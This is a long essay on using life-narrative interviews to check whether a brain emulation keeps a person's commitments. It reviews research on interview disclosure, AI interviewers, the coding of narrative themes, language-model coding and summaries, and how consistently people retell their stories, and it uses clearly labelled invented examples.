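At any one time a person has a single life story but may tell it somewhat differently depending on the situation, according to *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey* (Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas, 2018). A record contains one or a few of these tellings.

What people disclose in an interview depends partly on who is listening and who may listen later. In a version of McAdams's interview adapted for a psychology course, the interviewer promises that everything will stay anonymous and confidential and that no answer is wrong. *The longitudinal study of brief life narratives* (2022) reports that the MainLife researchers replaced names with pseudonyms and keep access to the transcripts highly restricted. A pre-upload record cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to describe one identifiable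 person, and the people most likely to consult it are that person's relatives. If Owen expects his brother to read the transcript, he may leave out the theft and how it affected him. It would help to let him seal some answers so that only an independent assessor could read them.

The choice of interviewer matters for a similar reason. Halina might explain less to a fellow volunteer, who already knows what a winter call-out is like, and admit less to her daughter. MainLife participants met a new interviewer in each wave so that they would tell their whole life story afresh rather than update the last version. A stranger is probably the best choice for most of a pre-upload record too, though some people will talk about the worst things only with someone they trust.

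People also like to look good. In the MainLife stories, themes of fulfilled love, care and belonging were about three times as common as unfulfilled ones, and themes of fulfilled achievement and mastery were nearly twice as common. Kemper and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to admit that something is missing from their lives, and that unfulfilled wishes don't fit the usual idea of how a life should go. But the participants may simply have had mostly good lives, and a reader can't tell from the transcripts alone which explanation is right.

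To compare cultures, Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas collected 15-minute life stories from 96 students in four equal groups: from a provincial Turkish town, from Istanbul, and from Frankfurt with either Turkish or German parents. The stories from Turkey were less coherent and more negative than the German ones, and included more family events. The researchers conclude that life stories suit people who define themselves as individuals better than people who define themselves through their ties to others. But the parents of the provincial students averaged about seven years of schooling and those of the German students more than thirteen, so social class may explain some of the difference. The two raters could also tell which group a story came from, and one of them knew the hypotheses.

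Culture may also explain why a firmly committed person tells a story without a turning point. For example, a woman who has looked after her parents and siblings all her life, and never thought of doing otherwise, might tell such a story.

There is no direct evidence on how people would answer if they knew that others would use the record to judge their emulation. They would probably give safe answers. If Halina thought her family might switch off an emulation that failed the comparison, she would have good reason to stick to stories she knows by heart and principles that are easy to repeat. She might also describe the person she would like the emulation to be. If the scan preserved her memory, the emulation would presumably remember the interview and could repeat her answers without consulting its present values.

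Researchers could test part of this now by telling half of a group of volunteers that strangers will later use the transcripts to decide which of two accounts is genuine, and telling the other half only that the interview is for research. They could then compare how often each half mentions something discreditable. Until someone does this, the best precaution is probably to start recording years before anyone decides on a scan.

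### AI interviewers

A full record would take many hours of interviewing, so one option is to have a language model conduct the interviews. *GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns McAdams's protocol into prompts. Each topic has its own session, with three to five seed questions. While the person talks, the system lists the events they mention, with dates and the people involved, and uses the list to write follow-up questions. It might ask why a certain name keeps coming up. It also summarizes earlier sessions for later ones and adjusts its tone to the emotions it detects.

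The printed prompts cover 20 of McAdams's 23 questions, leaving out the open question about beliefs, the life theme and the closing reflection. After the question about the most important value, they add one about a time when that value was tested, which is useful for recording commitments. They also instruct the model to help users question thoughts that seem unhelpful or unrealistic, for instance by suggesting shades of grey to someone who thinks in black and white. This technique comes from cognitive behavioural therapy and would do harm here. If Halina says that she will never again let anyone take her shift, the interviewer should find out what she means and not try to soften her view.

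Duan and colleagues first tested the system on simulated people. GPT-4-turbo played Barack Obama, the writer Catherine Helen Spence and the fictional Jane Eyre, answering from their books. The interviews covered 86% of the event dates in Obama's book, compared with 57% for the best of five ordinary language models. For Spence, the figures were 37% and 21%. These scores are generous, because an event counted as covered if its date matched. Only 69% of the events the system recorded for Obama were correct, which was much better than the other models but too low to justify keeping the list of events without the conversation.

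They then had 45 people at an American university talk to GuideLLM and GPT-4o for eight minutes each about a happy childhood memory, without knowing which was which. For fluency, 40% preferred GuideLLM and about 33% preferred GPT-4o. For comfort, 31% preferred GuideLLM and 40% preferred GPT-4o. Those gaps amount to three or four people. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, and eight minutes about a happy memory is a weak test of how a machine would handle a conversation about the worst day of someone's life.

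Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers in *Can AI interview?*, which they describe as the first study to compare the quality of the data directly. They randomly assigned university students to a typed interview with either a small language model or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers, who sat in an adjacent room. They analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with one's studies.

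| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Text per interview (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Text per answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took about 3 seconds to write a question, while the humans took 39. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but the study had too few students to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. Guven and colleagues also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the software repeated questions and in one case produced long, irrelevant passages.

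The skipped questions are the most worrying result for a life-story record. Guven and colleagues suggest that people may feel less awkward about refusing a machine, may have treated the conversation more like a survey, or may have tired of its many follow-ups. Only five people skipped questions, too few to tell which explanation is right. If people skip questions about getting help with coursework, they could well skip questions about their greatest regret. Some people might tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a person, though.

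Later systems may well do better, since GuideLLM ran on GPT-4o and Guven and colleagues deliberately chose a very small model. Ivey and colleagues have made such systems easier to compare by using simulated interviewees. In 15 interview studies with five AI interviewers and 450 people, the interviewers' scores with simulated interviewees predicted their scores with real people well. The average correlation was 0.86 across 12 measures, including how often an interviewer asks leading questions and how comfortable people feel. The studies covered weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work, so a life-story interviewer would need its own tests.

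One advantage of an AI interviewer is that the same one could interview Halina and, decades later, her emulation, with no memory of the first conversation. The human who interviewed Halina might be dead by the time an emulation existed, or might remember her answers and unconsciously steer the emulation towards them. Guven and colleagues point out that researchers can store a model that runs on their own computers and use exactly the same one again.

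A skilled human could reasonably ask the painful questions, while an AI handles extra and repeat sessions. Whoever conducts the interview, the record has to include the original audio. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, list problems with AI voice interviewers that include transcription errors, weak detection of emotion and uneven follow-up questions, and *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) adds summaries that omit relevant details.

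### Questions about commitments

The wording of a question affects how much useful material it produces, whoever asks it. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) studied this for personality traits, using language models to score people's responses to open-ended writing prompts. The scores agreed better with people's ratings of themselves when the prompt was written to bring out a particular trait than when it was generic, because people wrote more that was relevant to the trait.

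The finding concerns traits, and it rests on a comparison with self-ratings, which earlier evidence suggests are a poor guide to what appears in life stories. But the explanation is simple enough that it probably holds for commitments too. An interviewer who wants to know what Halina has given up out of loyalty should ask her directly, and not hope that it comes up when she is asked about a "turning point".

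The questions below are a proposal for doing this. Nobody has tested them, and Halina's answers are invented.

| Subject | Possible wording | What Halina might answer |
|---|---|---|
| To whom | Is there a person, group or cause you would stand by even at a serious cost to yourself? Who is included, and who isn't? | Anyone on the crew, whether I like them or not. Not everyone at the harbour. |
| On what ground | How did they come to have this claim on you? Would you feel the same if that had never happened? | A man drowned on my shift. These days I think I'd go anyway. |
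| At what cost | What is the most you have given up for this? Did anyone else pay for it? | A better job. My family could have used the money. |
| With what limits | What would you refuse to do, even for them? | Lie to an accident inquiry. |
| What would end it | What would have to happen for you to stop? Have you ever ended a tie like this one? | If the station knowingly sent people out in an unsafe boat. |

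Owen concealed a theft for his brother, so he would presumably draw the line somewhere else.

The first question begins with "is there" because some people will have no such commitment, and assuming they do would make the question leading. If the answer is yes, the interviewer should ask the other four questions and then ask whether there is another commitment. All five questions should come after the free narrative and McAdams's interview, and the record should mark which commitments the person had already mentioned unprompted.

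For the question about cost, the interviewer should keep asking until the answer includes a real event. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an interview chatbot with a rule that would work well here. The chatbot asks one follow-up at a time until it has the time, place, people, actions and outcome, plus at least two further points, such as a trade-off or a failed attempt. Friends or documents can then confirm some of the answer.

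The questions about limits and endings are harder to check because they are mostly hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what they would do. Halina may believe that she would never lie to an inquiry, then lie the first time a crewmate's job depends on it. Her answer is still useful because it shows what she thinks she owes, but the interviewer should also ask about the closest situation she has actually faced. "I don't know" is a good answer, and the interviewer should record it as it stands. An emulation that was certain where Halina had been unsure would be at least as suspect as one that disagreed with her.

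A trial of these questions could follow the logic of the study on trait prompts. Researchers would give one group of volunteers the five questions and another group the same number of general requests to say more. They would count how many particular people, reasons and sacrifices each group described. They would also need to ask the volunteers' friends about the sacrifices, because someone who has just claimed to be loyal may exaggerate when asked what they gave up for it.

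## How is an interview turned into scores?

Psychologists usually reduce a life story to a handful of scores by coding it, which means reading the transcript with a manual of written rules and marking each place where a theme occurs. Researchers can use the scores to compare hundreds of people, and an assessor could use them to compare Halina with her emulation instead of relying on a general impression that the two sound alike. But researchers developed most codes to study personality and well-being, and very few record whom a person is committed to.

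### From recording to data sheet

The German MainLife study followed the usual procedure. Kemper and colleagues transcribed each recording word for word, divided the transcript into clauses, and grouped the clauses into segments. A segment is typically one event that happened at a particular time, but it can also be a repeated event, a description or a summary. *MANUAL for Evaluations in narratives* (2012), by the MainLife researcher Tilmann Habermas, describes a data sheet with a row for each clause and a column for each variable, which the coder fills in.

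Coders need to know what to leave out as well as what to mark. *Manual Biographical Arguments* (Habermas, 2014) explains how to find statements that place an experience in the context of a whole life. It excludes statements that only depict an episode or list what happened. For example, "I joined the lifeboat at 25" would get no code, but "I joined at 25, after two years when I couldn't work near water" probably would get one, because it explains the timing by what came before.

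Coders should also be blind to anything about the narrator that might influence their judgment. Reischer, Fivecoat and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, collected written accounts from 116 spouses of the hardest problem they had faced as a couple during the first months of the pandemic. An expert trained four novice coders, who did not see how satisfied each spouse was with the marriage. If they had, they might have found more closeness in the stories of happy couples.

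Next, the researchers check whether the coders agree. In the MainLife study, two people coded agency and another two coded communion. The two coders in each pair independently coded the same 20 life stories, and their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.79 for every kind of agency and 0.86 for every kind of communion. Each coder then coded half of the remaining stories alone, so most stories had only one coder per theme.

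People can start to apply a rule differently after months of coding, which researchers call drift. To detect it, Kemper and colleagues had both coders score the same 12 stories, mixed in with the rest, without telling them. The lowest kappa on these stories was 0.72 for agency and 0.87 for communion, so the coders had stayed fairly consistent, although agency was still harder to code.

Reischer and colleagues used a more labor-intensive method. Two people coded each theme in every story, discussed their disagreements, and called in the expert if they couldn't settle one. A few mistakes by a single coder hardly affect averages across 561 life stories, but they could decide the result when there is only one record and one retelling, so an assessor of an emulation should use a second coder.

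Coding rules often change during a project. In *Guidelines for Establishing Reliability When Coding Narrative Data*, Syed and Nelson (2015) describe establishing reliability as an evolving process, and Reischer's team revised its codebook while coding small batches of stories. If researchers coded Halina's interview this year and her emulation's retelling in forty years, a difference between the scores might come from changes in the codebook. To avoid this, the later team would have to code both transcripts afresh, in mixed order, which requires that someone has kept the original.

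### The main codes

*Themes of Agency and Communion In Significant Autobiographical Scenes* lists four subthemes of agency and four of communion. The MainLife coders used the same eight, some under slightly different names. The descriptions below are paraphrases, and the averages come from Kemper and colleagues.

| Theme | Subtheme | What the narrator describes | Average per 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
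| Agency | Self-mastery | Successfully controlling or improving oneself | 4.7 |
| Agency | Status or victory | Winning, or gaining standing among others | 2.5 |
| Agency | Achievement or responsibility | Succeeding at a task, or taking on an important duty | 4.5 |
| Agency | Empowerment | Drawing strength from someone or something greater | 0.3 |
| Communion | Love or friendship | Closeness to another person | 10.5 |
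| Communion | Dialogue | A good conversation, valued for its own sake | 0.5 |
| Communion | Caring or help | Looking after someone | 1.6 |
| Communion | Unity or togetherness | Belonging to a group | 4.8 |

Love and friendship make up 60% of all the communion in these stories. Halina's loyalty includes two crew members she can't stand, so it would mostly count as caring or togetherness. An emulation could lose that loyalty and still get a respectable communion score by talking about its friends.

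The codes seem related to motives. In three studies with more than 350 people, those whose life stories had more agentic themes also scored higher for achievement and power motivation on a test in which people make up stories about pictures, and higher on questionnaires about dominance and achievement. This is some evidence that agency scores aren't merely noise, although people with very different values can be highly motivated to achieve.

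Two studies that both report "agency" may have measured it differently. The MainLife coders counted how many of the four subthemes occurred in each segment and kept a separate count for unfulfilled wishes. Reischer's coders gave each whole story a single rating from −2 to 2 for how much the narrator could affect their own life and start changes. A man's story about repeatedly trying and failing to get a job would add to the MainLife count of unfulfilled agency, but it might get a low or middling rating from Reischer's coders.

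A coder usually has to consider the whole scene to mark redemption (bad leading to good) or contamination (good turning bad), because no single sentence contains the change.

Meaning-making concerns what the narrator concludes from an event. Reischer and colleagues scored it from 0, for no meaning, to 3, for an insight. Higher scores indicate more reflection, regardless of its content, so "I learned to put my crew first" and "I learned never to put anyone before myself" could both score 3.

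Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas coded a narrower form of autobiographical reasoning, which they call self-event connections, where the narrator links a specific event to their personality or personal values. Some connections are about change, as when an event alters what someone values or shows them something new about themselves. Others are about stability, as when someone explains an action by the kind of person they have always been. Two coders agreed on these connections at a kappa of 0.85. This code is one of the few standard ones that mention values, but it doesn't distinguish one value from another.

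Coherence is about how well the story holds together. *Narrative identity in addictive disorders* defines it as the ordering of events in time and place and the causal links between them, which allow a listener who knows nothing of the events to follow. For *Impaired coherence of life narratives of patients with schizophrenia*, two raters gave each life story separate scores for how well it explained the development of the narrator's personality and for whether a common thread ran through it. They agreed less about the common thread, at 0.73 against 0.85 for development. (These are intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between ratings on a scale and, like kappa, reach 1 when it is perfect.)

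With so many codes in use, it is natural to wonder how many different things they measure. McLean, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical structure of narrative identity*, looked for groups of codes that rise and fall together from person to person, and found three:

- motivational and affective themes, including agency, communion and redemption
- autobiographical reasoning
- structure, including coherence.

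None of the three factors is about what a person values. The analysis could only find patterns among the codes that researchers had entered, so this does not show that values are missing from life stories. But a reader could not tell from Halina's scores on all three factors whether she was loyal to her crew, to her church or to nobody in particular.

### Eighty words, coded line by line

In this invented passage, Halina describes the winter after she turned down the better-paid post:

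> A ferry line down the coast offered me a job as chief engineer at 50 percent more pay. I turned it down because the lifeboat would have been one person short all winter. My husband hardly spoke to me until Easter. In February we pulled a trawlerman out, and I kept him breathing until the ambulance came. Afterwards the whole crew sat in my kitchen till four, and I felt I belonged there. I learned that winter that I'm not someone who leaves.

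The table applies the MainLife rules, treating each sentence as a segment.

| | What happens | Agency | Communion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The job offer | Status | None |
| 2 | She turns it down for the crew | None | Caring |
| 3 | Her husband's silence | None | Unfulfilled love |
| 4 | She keeps a man alive | Achievement | Caring |
| 5 | The crew in her kitchen | None | Togetherness |
| 6 | What the winter taught her | None | None |

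Some of these decisions are debatable. A second coder might see the refusal in line 2 as taking on a responsibility, which counts as agency, and the self-knowledge in line 6 as self-mastery. Such disagreements are why the agreement check is needed, and adding an example to the manual would settle them.

To get a score, Kemper and colleagues add up the codes for a theme, divide by the number of segments, and multiply by 100:

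theme score = (number of theme codes / number of segments) × 100

Halina's passage has three fulfilled communion codes in six segments, so its communion score is (3 / 6) × 100 = 50. Its agency score is (2 / 6) × 100, or about 33, and its unfulfilled communion score is about 17. Whole MainLife stories average 17 for communion and 12 for agency. A short passage about one dramatic winter would naturally score higher than a life story, which also includes schools, flats and holidays.

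The maximum score is 400, not 100, because a segment can contain all four subthemes of communion. The score also depends heavily on how the coder divides the text. Trained MainLife coders would probably divide this passage into fewer than six segments. If they treated the job offer and its consequences as one segment, the rescue as another, and the rest as a third, the same three codes would give (3 / 3) × 100 = 100.

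The last sentence of the passage would probably earn the top mark for meaning-making. It is also a self-event connection about change, because Halina learned something new about herself from that winter. If she had said "I turned it down because I'm not someone who leaves", the connection would have been about stability, although the event and the value would be the same. A coder would probably not mark redemption, because she doesn't present the bad part, her husband's silence, as leading to the good part, the night in the kitchen.

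### What disappears from the score

Suppose Owen, the harbour accountant, tells a similar story. A firm in the city offers him a partnership, and he turns it down because his younger brother would otherwise have been alone all winter. His girlfriend hardly speaks to him until Easter. In February he finds his brother unconscious and keeps him breathing until the ambulance comes. Afterwards the whole family sits in his kitchen, and he feels he belongs there. He says he learned that winter that he is not someone who leaves.

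Owen gets the same codes as Halina on every line, and therefore the same scores. If Halina's emulation told Owen's story, with her brother in place of the crew, it would have the same theme scores as Halina but a different commitment.

A commitment can also be left out of a full-length story with little effect on the total score. Suppose Halina's life story has 60 segments, including the six above, and the other 54 contain seven communion codes. Her communion score is (10 / 60) × 100, or 16.7. If her emulation left out the whole winter, the most important episode, and told everything else unchanged, its score would be (7 / 54) × 100, or 13.0. The difference of 3.7 points is less than a third of the standard deviation among MainLife stories, which is 13.1, so a reader comparing the two scores would not suspect that the episode was missing.

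Conversely, if the emulation kept all ten communion codes but added 20 segments about engine maintenance, its score would fall to 12.5. The formula measures how often a theme occurs relative to the interview's length, so a change in how much the emulation talks can look like a loss of affection.

Codes can be written to record who or what a person is loyal to. Reischer and colleagues added a code called familismo for stories in which the narrator described a connection to relatives other than their spouse, or a belief that family members should support each other. This code would separate Owen's story from Halina's. Two coders agreed about familismo in 83% of cases, so coders can apply such a code reasonably well. Frimer's manual for coding Schwartz's values, which counts benevolence and universalism, is more directly about values but would still put loyalty to a brother and loyalty to a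 crew under the same heading.

The researchers report a kappa of 0.66 for agreement on familismo, using a variant that treats chance agreement as 50% however rare the theme is. This can inflate the score. In the earlier example of a rare theme, the variant would give 0.80 instead of the ordinary kappa of 0.44. An assessor should therefore report how many scenes about a commitment both coders found, alongside any kappa.

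### Predicting personality with a language model

Coding is slow, and several research teams have tried to automate parts of it. *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, by the psychologist Joshua Oltmanns and colleagues, describes the largest project, which used 1,409 life-narrative interviews with older adults in St. Louis, averaging about 20 minutes each. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on transcripts paired with the narrators' scores on a standard trait questionnaire, then tested it on transcripts not used in training. The predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.40. Personality ratings from people who knew the narrators also supported the predictions.

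*Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on this with nearly the same set of interviews. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the average transcript has about 2,500 words. A common workaround is to cut the transcript into overlapping sections, make a prediction from each, and take the middle value. The paper instead uses a second network that reads the sections in order and learns which ones to give more weight.

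The ordinary method explained between 4% and 19% of the differences in people's trait scores, depending on the trait. The new method explained 30% for both openness and conscientiousness, 50% for extraversion and 52% for neuroticism. The neuroticism result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.72, which is high for an interview of this length. For agreeableness, adding the second network raised the figure from 4% to 43%. Another team needs to confirm such a large improvement with other interviews before anyone relies on it.

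Even if the result holds up, it has limited relevance to the checking problem. The researchers trained the model to reproduce questionnaire scores, so even from a perfect version, Halina's family would learn only how she would have answered a 240-item trait questionnaire. Her life story was recorded to preserve what such questionnaires miss. Researchers could train a similar model to predict sacrifices that friends had confirmed, but they would need records of such sacrifices for many people.

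### How well do machines agree with human coders?

Researchers can give a general-purpose language model a definition and ask it to rate a text, without first training it on thousands of examples. *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026) applied this method to 106 American veterans' accounts of leaving the military. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used a definition of transition stress, meaning the strain of adjusting to civilian life, to rate the accounts on a scale from 1 to 5.

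Ten experts rated 20 of the transcripts on the same scale. The model's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.954 with the experts' average and differed from it by about half a point. The model did as well with no sample ratings as with several. Across all 106 transcripts, its ratings also correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult the transition had been. The team estimates that its experts would have needed at least 175 hours to rate the full set, while the model took less than half an hour.

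This is an impressive result for stress, on which the experts agreed well. The researchers then gave the same model a much harder task, which was to compare the 43 veterans it had rated as highly stressed with the 37 it had rated as least stressed and describe how the groups differed in agency, communion, redemption and several other themes. It described the low-stress veterans as active and their stories as redemptive, and the high-stress veterans as passive and isolated.

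No human coder checked those descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that future studies should do so. The pattern is plausible, but a model told to find differences between unhappy and contented people will probably find them, and anyone would guess "passive" and "isolated". The agreement of 0.954 applies only to stress and doesn't show how well the model codes agency or communion.

A direct test of those two themes had much worse results. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), human judges and a language model assessed children's stories for agency, communion, ability and emphasis on family. The human judges agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Agreement between the model and the judges was only 0.18 to 0.36 on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the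 gap is large, and the judges' agreement shows that people could apply the definitions. However, the stories were machine-written, and a person's account of her own life could be easier or harder to judge.

The same researchers also tried counting words associated with each theme. The counts correlated with human judgments at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, and the agency figure was compatible with no correlation. One plausible reason is that people often mention friends and love by name when they describe closeness, whereas agency depends on who does what to whom, and sentences with opposite meanings, such as "I stopped the engine" and "the engine stopped me", can contain nearly the same words.

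*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) also reports poor results. It tested whether seven language models could identify 121 features of rituals in 567 passages by anthropologists. The models did worst with long texts, ambiguous concepts and features graded on a scale, all of which are common in life-story coding. They also tended to fail on the features about which human coders disagreed. A model is therefore unlikely to resolve a disagreement between two trained people about whether a passage shows loyalty if it is given the same definition they used.

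A test on the Rorschach inkblot task shows why one agreement figure is not enough. A language model looked for images of damage or sadness, such as a butterfly with a broken wing, in 2,176 answers from 84 people. Such images appear in only about 5% of answers. The model agreed with human assessors at kappas of 0.72 to 0.74 on individual answers, while agreement on each person's total was 0.94 or more.

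Coders agree more on totals than on individual scenes because errors cancel out. If one coder finds ten acts of care in Halina's story and another finds a different ten, their totals match. This does little harm in a study of how care relates to well-being, but an assessor who wants to know whether Halina still cares about her crew needs to know which ten acts they were. A machine coder used for this purpose should therefore have to match human coders on particular scenes in Halina's own transcripts. It should also code the same transcript several times, because if its results vary between runs, it can't reliably detect a change in a person.

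### What machine summaries leave out

Assessors could ask a language model to summarise each life story and list the person's values, instead of using codes. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 interviews from an American study led by Dan McAdams, a co-author of the paper. The interviewees were Black and white adults, and the researchers used only the part of each interview in which the person described the chapters of their life. Three small open models wrote the summaries, because a privacy agreement ruled out sending the interviews to commercial systems.

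For one woman, who had worked as a secretary and then raised three children, a model listed family, hard work, determination, gratitude, resilience, personal growth, simplicity and contentment. These are reasonable guesses, but they would suit many people. Across all the interviews, the models named resilience, family and personal growth most often. Subbiah and colleagues found the summaries too positive overall, and note that language models tend to give stories positive endings.

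To look for bias, the researchers had each model summarise the same interview with and without a sentence giving the narrator's race and gender. The life story stayed the same, so any consistent change in the list of values must have come from the added sentence. When that sentence described a Black man, all three models became less likely to name self-awareness or growth. One model named hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Most of these shifts were small, but an assessor comparing one person with one emulation could not average them out.

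Three psychology researchers who knew the interviews well also read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. Their ratings matched 58% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44, so people disagree about what makes a summary fair. They agreed more consistently that the models omitted or played down painful events, which is a serious fault. The summaries of one interview repeatedly left out the death of the narrator's brother. A summary of another interview did not mention that the woman had been molested as a child, though she had talked about it at length. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject.

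Some summaries also misstated why people felt as they did. One man described doing well at school and then falling into addiction, partly because of his family. The summary described his whole life as revolving around addiction. Another interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a model's summary described this as hatred of white people.

The three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which was very small by late-2026 standards. Larger models may leave out less, but Subbiah and colleagues suspect they might introduce subtler bias, because the smallest of the three produced the fewest stereotypes. Three small models and eight interviews are too few to establish this.

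For a pre-upload record, the omissions could be worse than the stereotypes. A model might reduce both Halina's interview and her emulation's retelling to resilience, community and hard work. The two summaries would then match even if the emulation had never mentioned the man who drowned on her shift. An assessor could still use a summary to find the relevant pages of a long transcript, as long as someone then read the transcript itself.

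## How much of their life story do people tell again, and why does it change?

People tell their life story differently each time. If Halina were never scanned and gave a second interview four years after the first, she might leave out the winter the engine room flooded. She might include it but dwell on how frightened she was, rather than on how well the crew coped, as she had the first time. Or she might tell it the same way and draw a different lesson from it. Psychologists have studied all three kinds of change, in events, themes and interpretation, and they know most about events. Their results matter for uploading because a family can't reasonably want an emulation to repeat Halina's story more closely than Halina herself would have.

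### The same events

Köber and Habermas (2017), in *How stable is the personal past?*, compared 523 of the MainLife study's 15-minute life stories, told by 164 people. Four groups, aged 8, 12, 16 and 20 in 2003, told their life stories twice within two weeks that year and again in 2007 and 2011. Two older groups, aged about 40 and 65 when they joined, told theirs in 2007 and 2011. For each segment of an earlier story, coders checked whether the later story mentioned the same event. Two coders agreed closely on these judgments, with a kappa of 0.95.

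The table gives the share of segments from the earlier telling that people told again in the later one. The four-year figures compare 2007 with 2011, except the figure for 12-year-olds, which compares 2003 with 2007.

| Age at the later telling | After two weeks | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | – | – |
| 12 | 39% | 12% | – |
| 16 | 49% | 27% | 9% |
| 20 | 60% | 34% | 20% |
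| 24 | – | 41% | 24% |
| 28 | – | 58% | 39% |
| 44 | – | 60% | – |
| 69 | – | 63% | – |

Surprisingly, 20-year-olds left out two fifths of what they had said just two weeks earlier, although little happens to most people in that time. Köber and Habermas therefore think the two-week figures reflect the reliability of the method more than the stability of people's identities. Older people's stories changed less, and the 69-year-olds repeated slightly more after four years than the 20-year-olds did after two weeks. But nobody interviewed the older groups two weeks apart, so the 37% that the 69-year-olds left out may reflect four years of change, or they might have left out much of it after two weeks anyway.

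Halina is 62, so the oldest group resembles her most. If her record contained 60 segments, she would probably repeat about 38 of them four years later and leave out the other 22, even if nothing was wrong with her. This estimate is rough because the oldest group had about 30 people, whom the researchers recruited through flyers and university courses for adults. There are also no figures for people her age over intervals of eight years or more.

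Köber and Habermas mostly report percentages that they have corrected for age. Four years is a third of a 12-year-old's life but only a sixteenth of a 65-year-old's, and both have to fit the new years into the same 15 minutes. So the researchers adjusted each person's figure:

corrected overlap = observed overlap × (age at later telling / age at earlier telling)

This raises the youngest group's overlap between 2007 and 2011 from 27% to about 36%, but the oldest group's only from 63% to 67%. The six groups together repeated an average of 55% over those four years with the correction and about 47% without it. An assessor who counts events in two transcripts gets an uncorrected number and should compare it with other uncorrected numbers, preferably from people of the same age. The corrected percentages also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so someone who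 repeated only 33% would not have been unusual.

### Whole lives and single scenes

Before each telling of their life story, participants wrote seven important memories on cards. Only 36% of these memories appeared again on the cards after four years (corrected for age), compared with 55% of the segments in their life stories. One of the youngest participants, whom Köber and Habermas call Benjamin, wrote karate on a card in 2003 and 2007 but not in 2011, though he still talked about it when he told his life story that year.

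Studies that asked for separate scenes have found even less overlap. In *Continuity and Change in the Life Story*, McAdams, Bauer and colleagues (2006) asked college students to write detailed accounts of ten key scenes, and asked again three months and three years later. The table adds other results that Köber and Habermas collected.

| What people told | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten key scenes, in writing (students) | 3 months | 22.5% of events repeated |
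| The same ten key scenes | 3 years | 17.2% repeated |
| Important events involving people close to them, told aloud | 6 months | 12% repeated |
| The same kind of event, in another study | 5 years | 11.4% repeated |
| Childhood memories, with the same cues each time (students) | 3 years | 22.2% repeated |
| Earliest memory (women) | Yearly for 4 years | 82% of the women named the same event |

In the study of key scenes, nearly all the turnover happened in the first three months, and the share of scenes people told again fell by only another five percentage points over the rest of the three years. Growing up can't explain most of this turnover. More likely, many events could serve as a "turning point" or a "high point", and people pick whichever comes to mind that day. People answer much more consistently when a question has only one right answer, such as a question about their earliest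 memories. More than half of another group of women, interviewed at 21, 33 and 43, chose the same two earliest memories every time.

People repeat more of their whole life stories than of their key scenes, probably because they tell the stories in order from birth and each event reminds them of the next. This advantage appeared only over several years, and only from about the age of 16. After two weeks, the younger participants repeated more of their cards than of their stories.

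If Halina and her emulation both answered McAdams's questions about eight key scenes, and their answers matched only as well as the students' answers matched their own earlier ones, they would choose the same event for one or two scenes. Older narrators would probably match more often. Still, her family shouldn't be alarmed if the emulation chose a different low point. They would learn more by asking about a specific event, such as what happened on her first call-out with the lifeboat.

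### Events that happen to everyone

Some events come back more reliably than others. Köber and Habermas sorted everything people mentioned into 97 categories and classed 47 of them as typical, meaning that people in the culture expect them at a certain age. Starting school, falling in love for the first time, marrying and retiring are examples. Over four years, people repeated 65% of the typical events in their life stories and 52% of the others. (Both figures are corrected for age.)

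Part of this gap may come from the coding. A typical event counted as repeated if the later story mentioned it in a single clause, but any other event needed two. The researchers' reason was that people often use milestones to date other things, as in "since the wedding", and they add that most milestones got more than one clause anyway. This rule didn't apply to the memory cards, where the figures were 42% for typical events and 31% for others. That gap is about as large, so the rule is probably not the main cause.

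This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to recognize a person by their story, because the most stable parts are the ones a stranger could guess. Over eight years, Benjamin kept his birth, primary school and the start of high school in his story, but dropped his eighth birthday party and the joy of getting a PlayStation. An emulation that recited Halina's schooling, marriage and first job would match her record fairly well, but it would match the record of any other woman her age in the same town nearly as well. The drowned man, the lifeboat and the post Halina turned down belong to the less stable category.

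But about half of these less typical events came back, and typical events made up no more than half of what people told at any age. The average for "other" events also covers everything from deaths to hobbies and birthday presents. An event that underlies someone's commitment may well be more likely to be retold than that average suggests. Nobody seems to have measured this, though coders could easily do so with existing transcripts by marking such events in the first telling and looking for them in the second.

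### The same themes

People can change which events they include and still tell much the same kind of story. Kemper and colleagues describe a MainLife participant they call Yasemin. At 20, she told how she had come to Germany from a Turkish village, been bullied at school, and finally decided to hit back. At 24 she added the political groups she had joined at university, at 28 the student protests, and at 32 how loved she felt when she got married. Each new version covered more of her life, but all of them showed her wanting to belong and to take charge.

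The results are less clear-cut than Yasemin's story. This table shows the correlations between people's scores for fulfilled and unfulfilled themes on two occasions. The 2003 interviews included only the four youngest groups.

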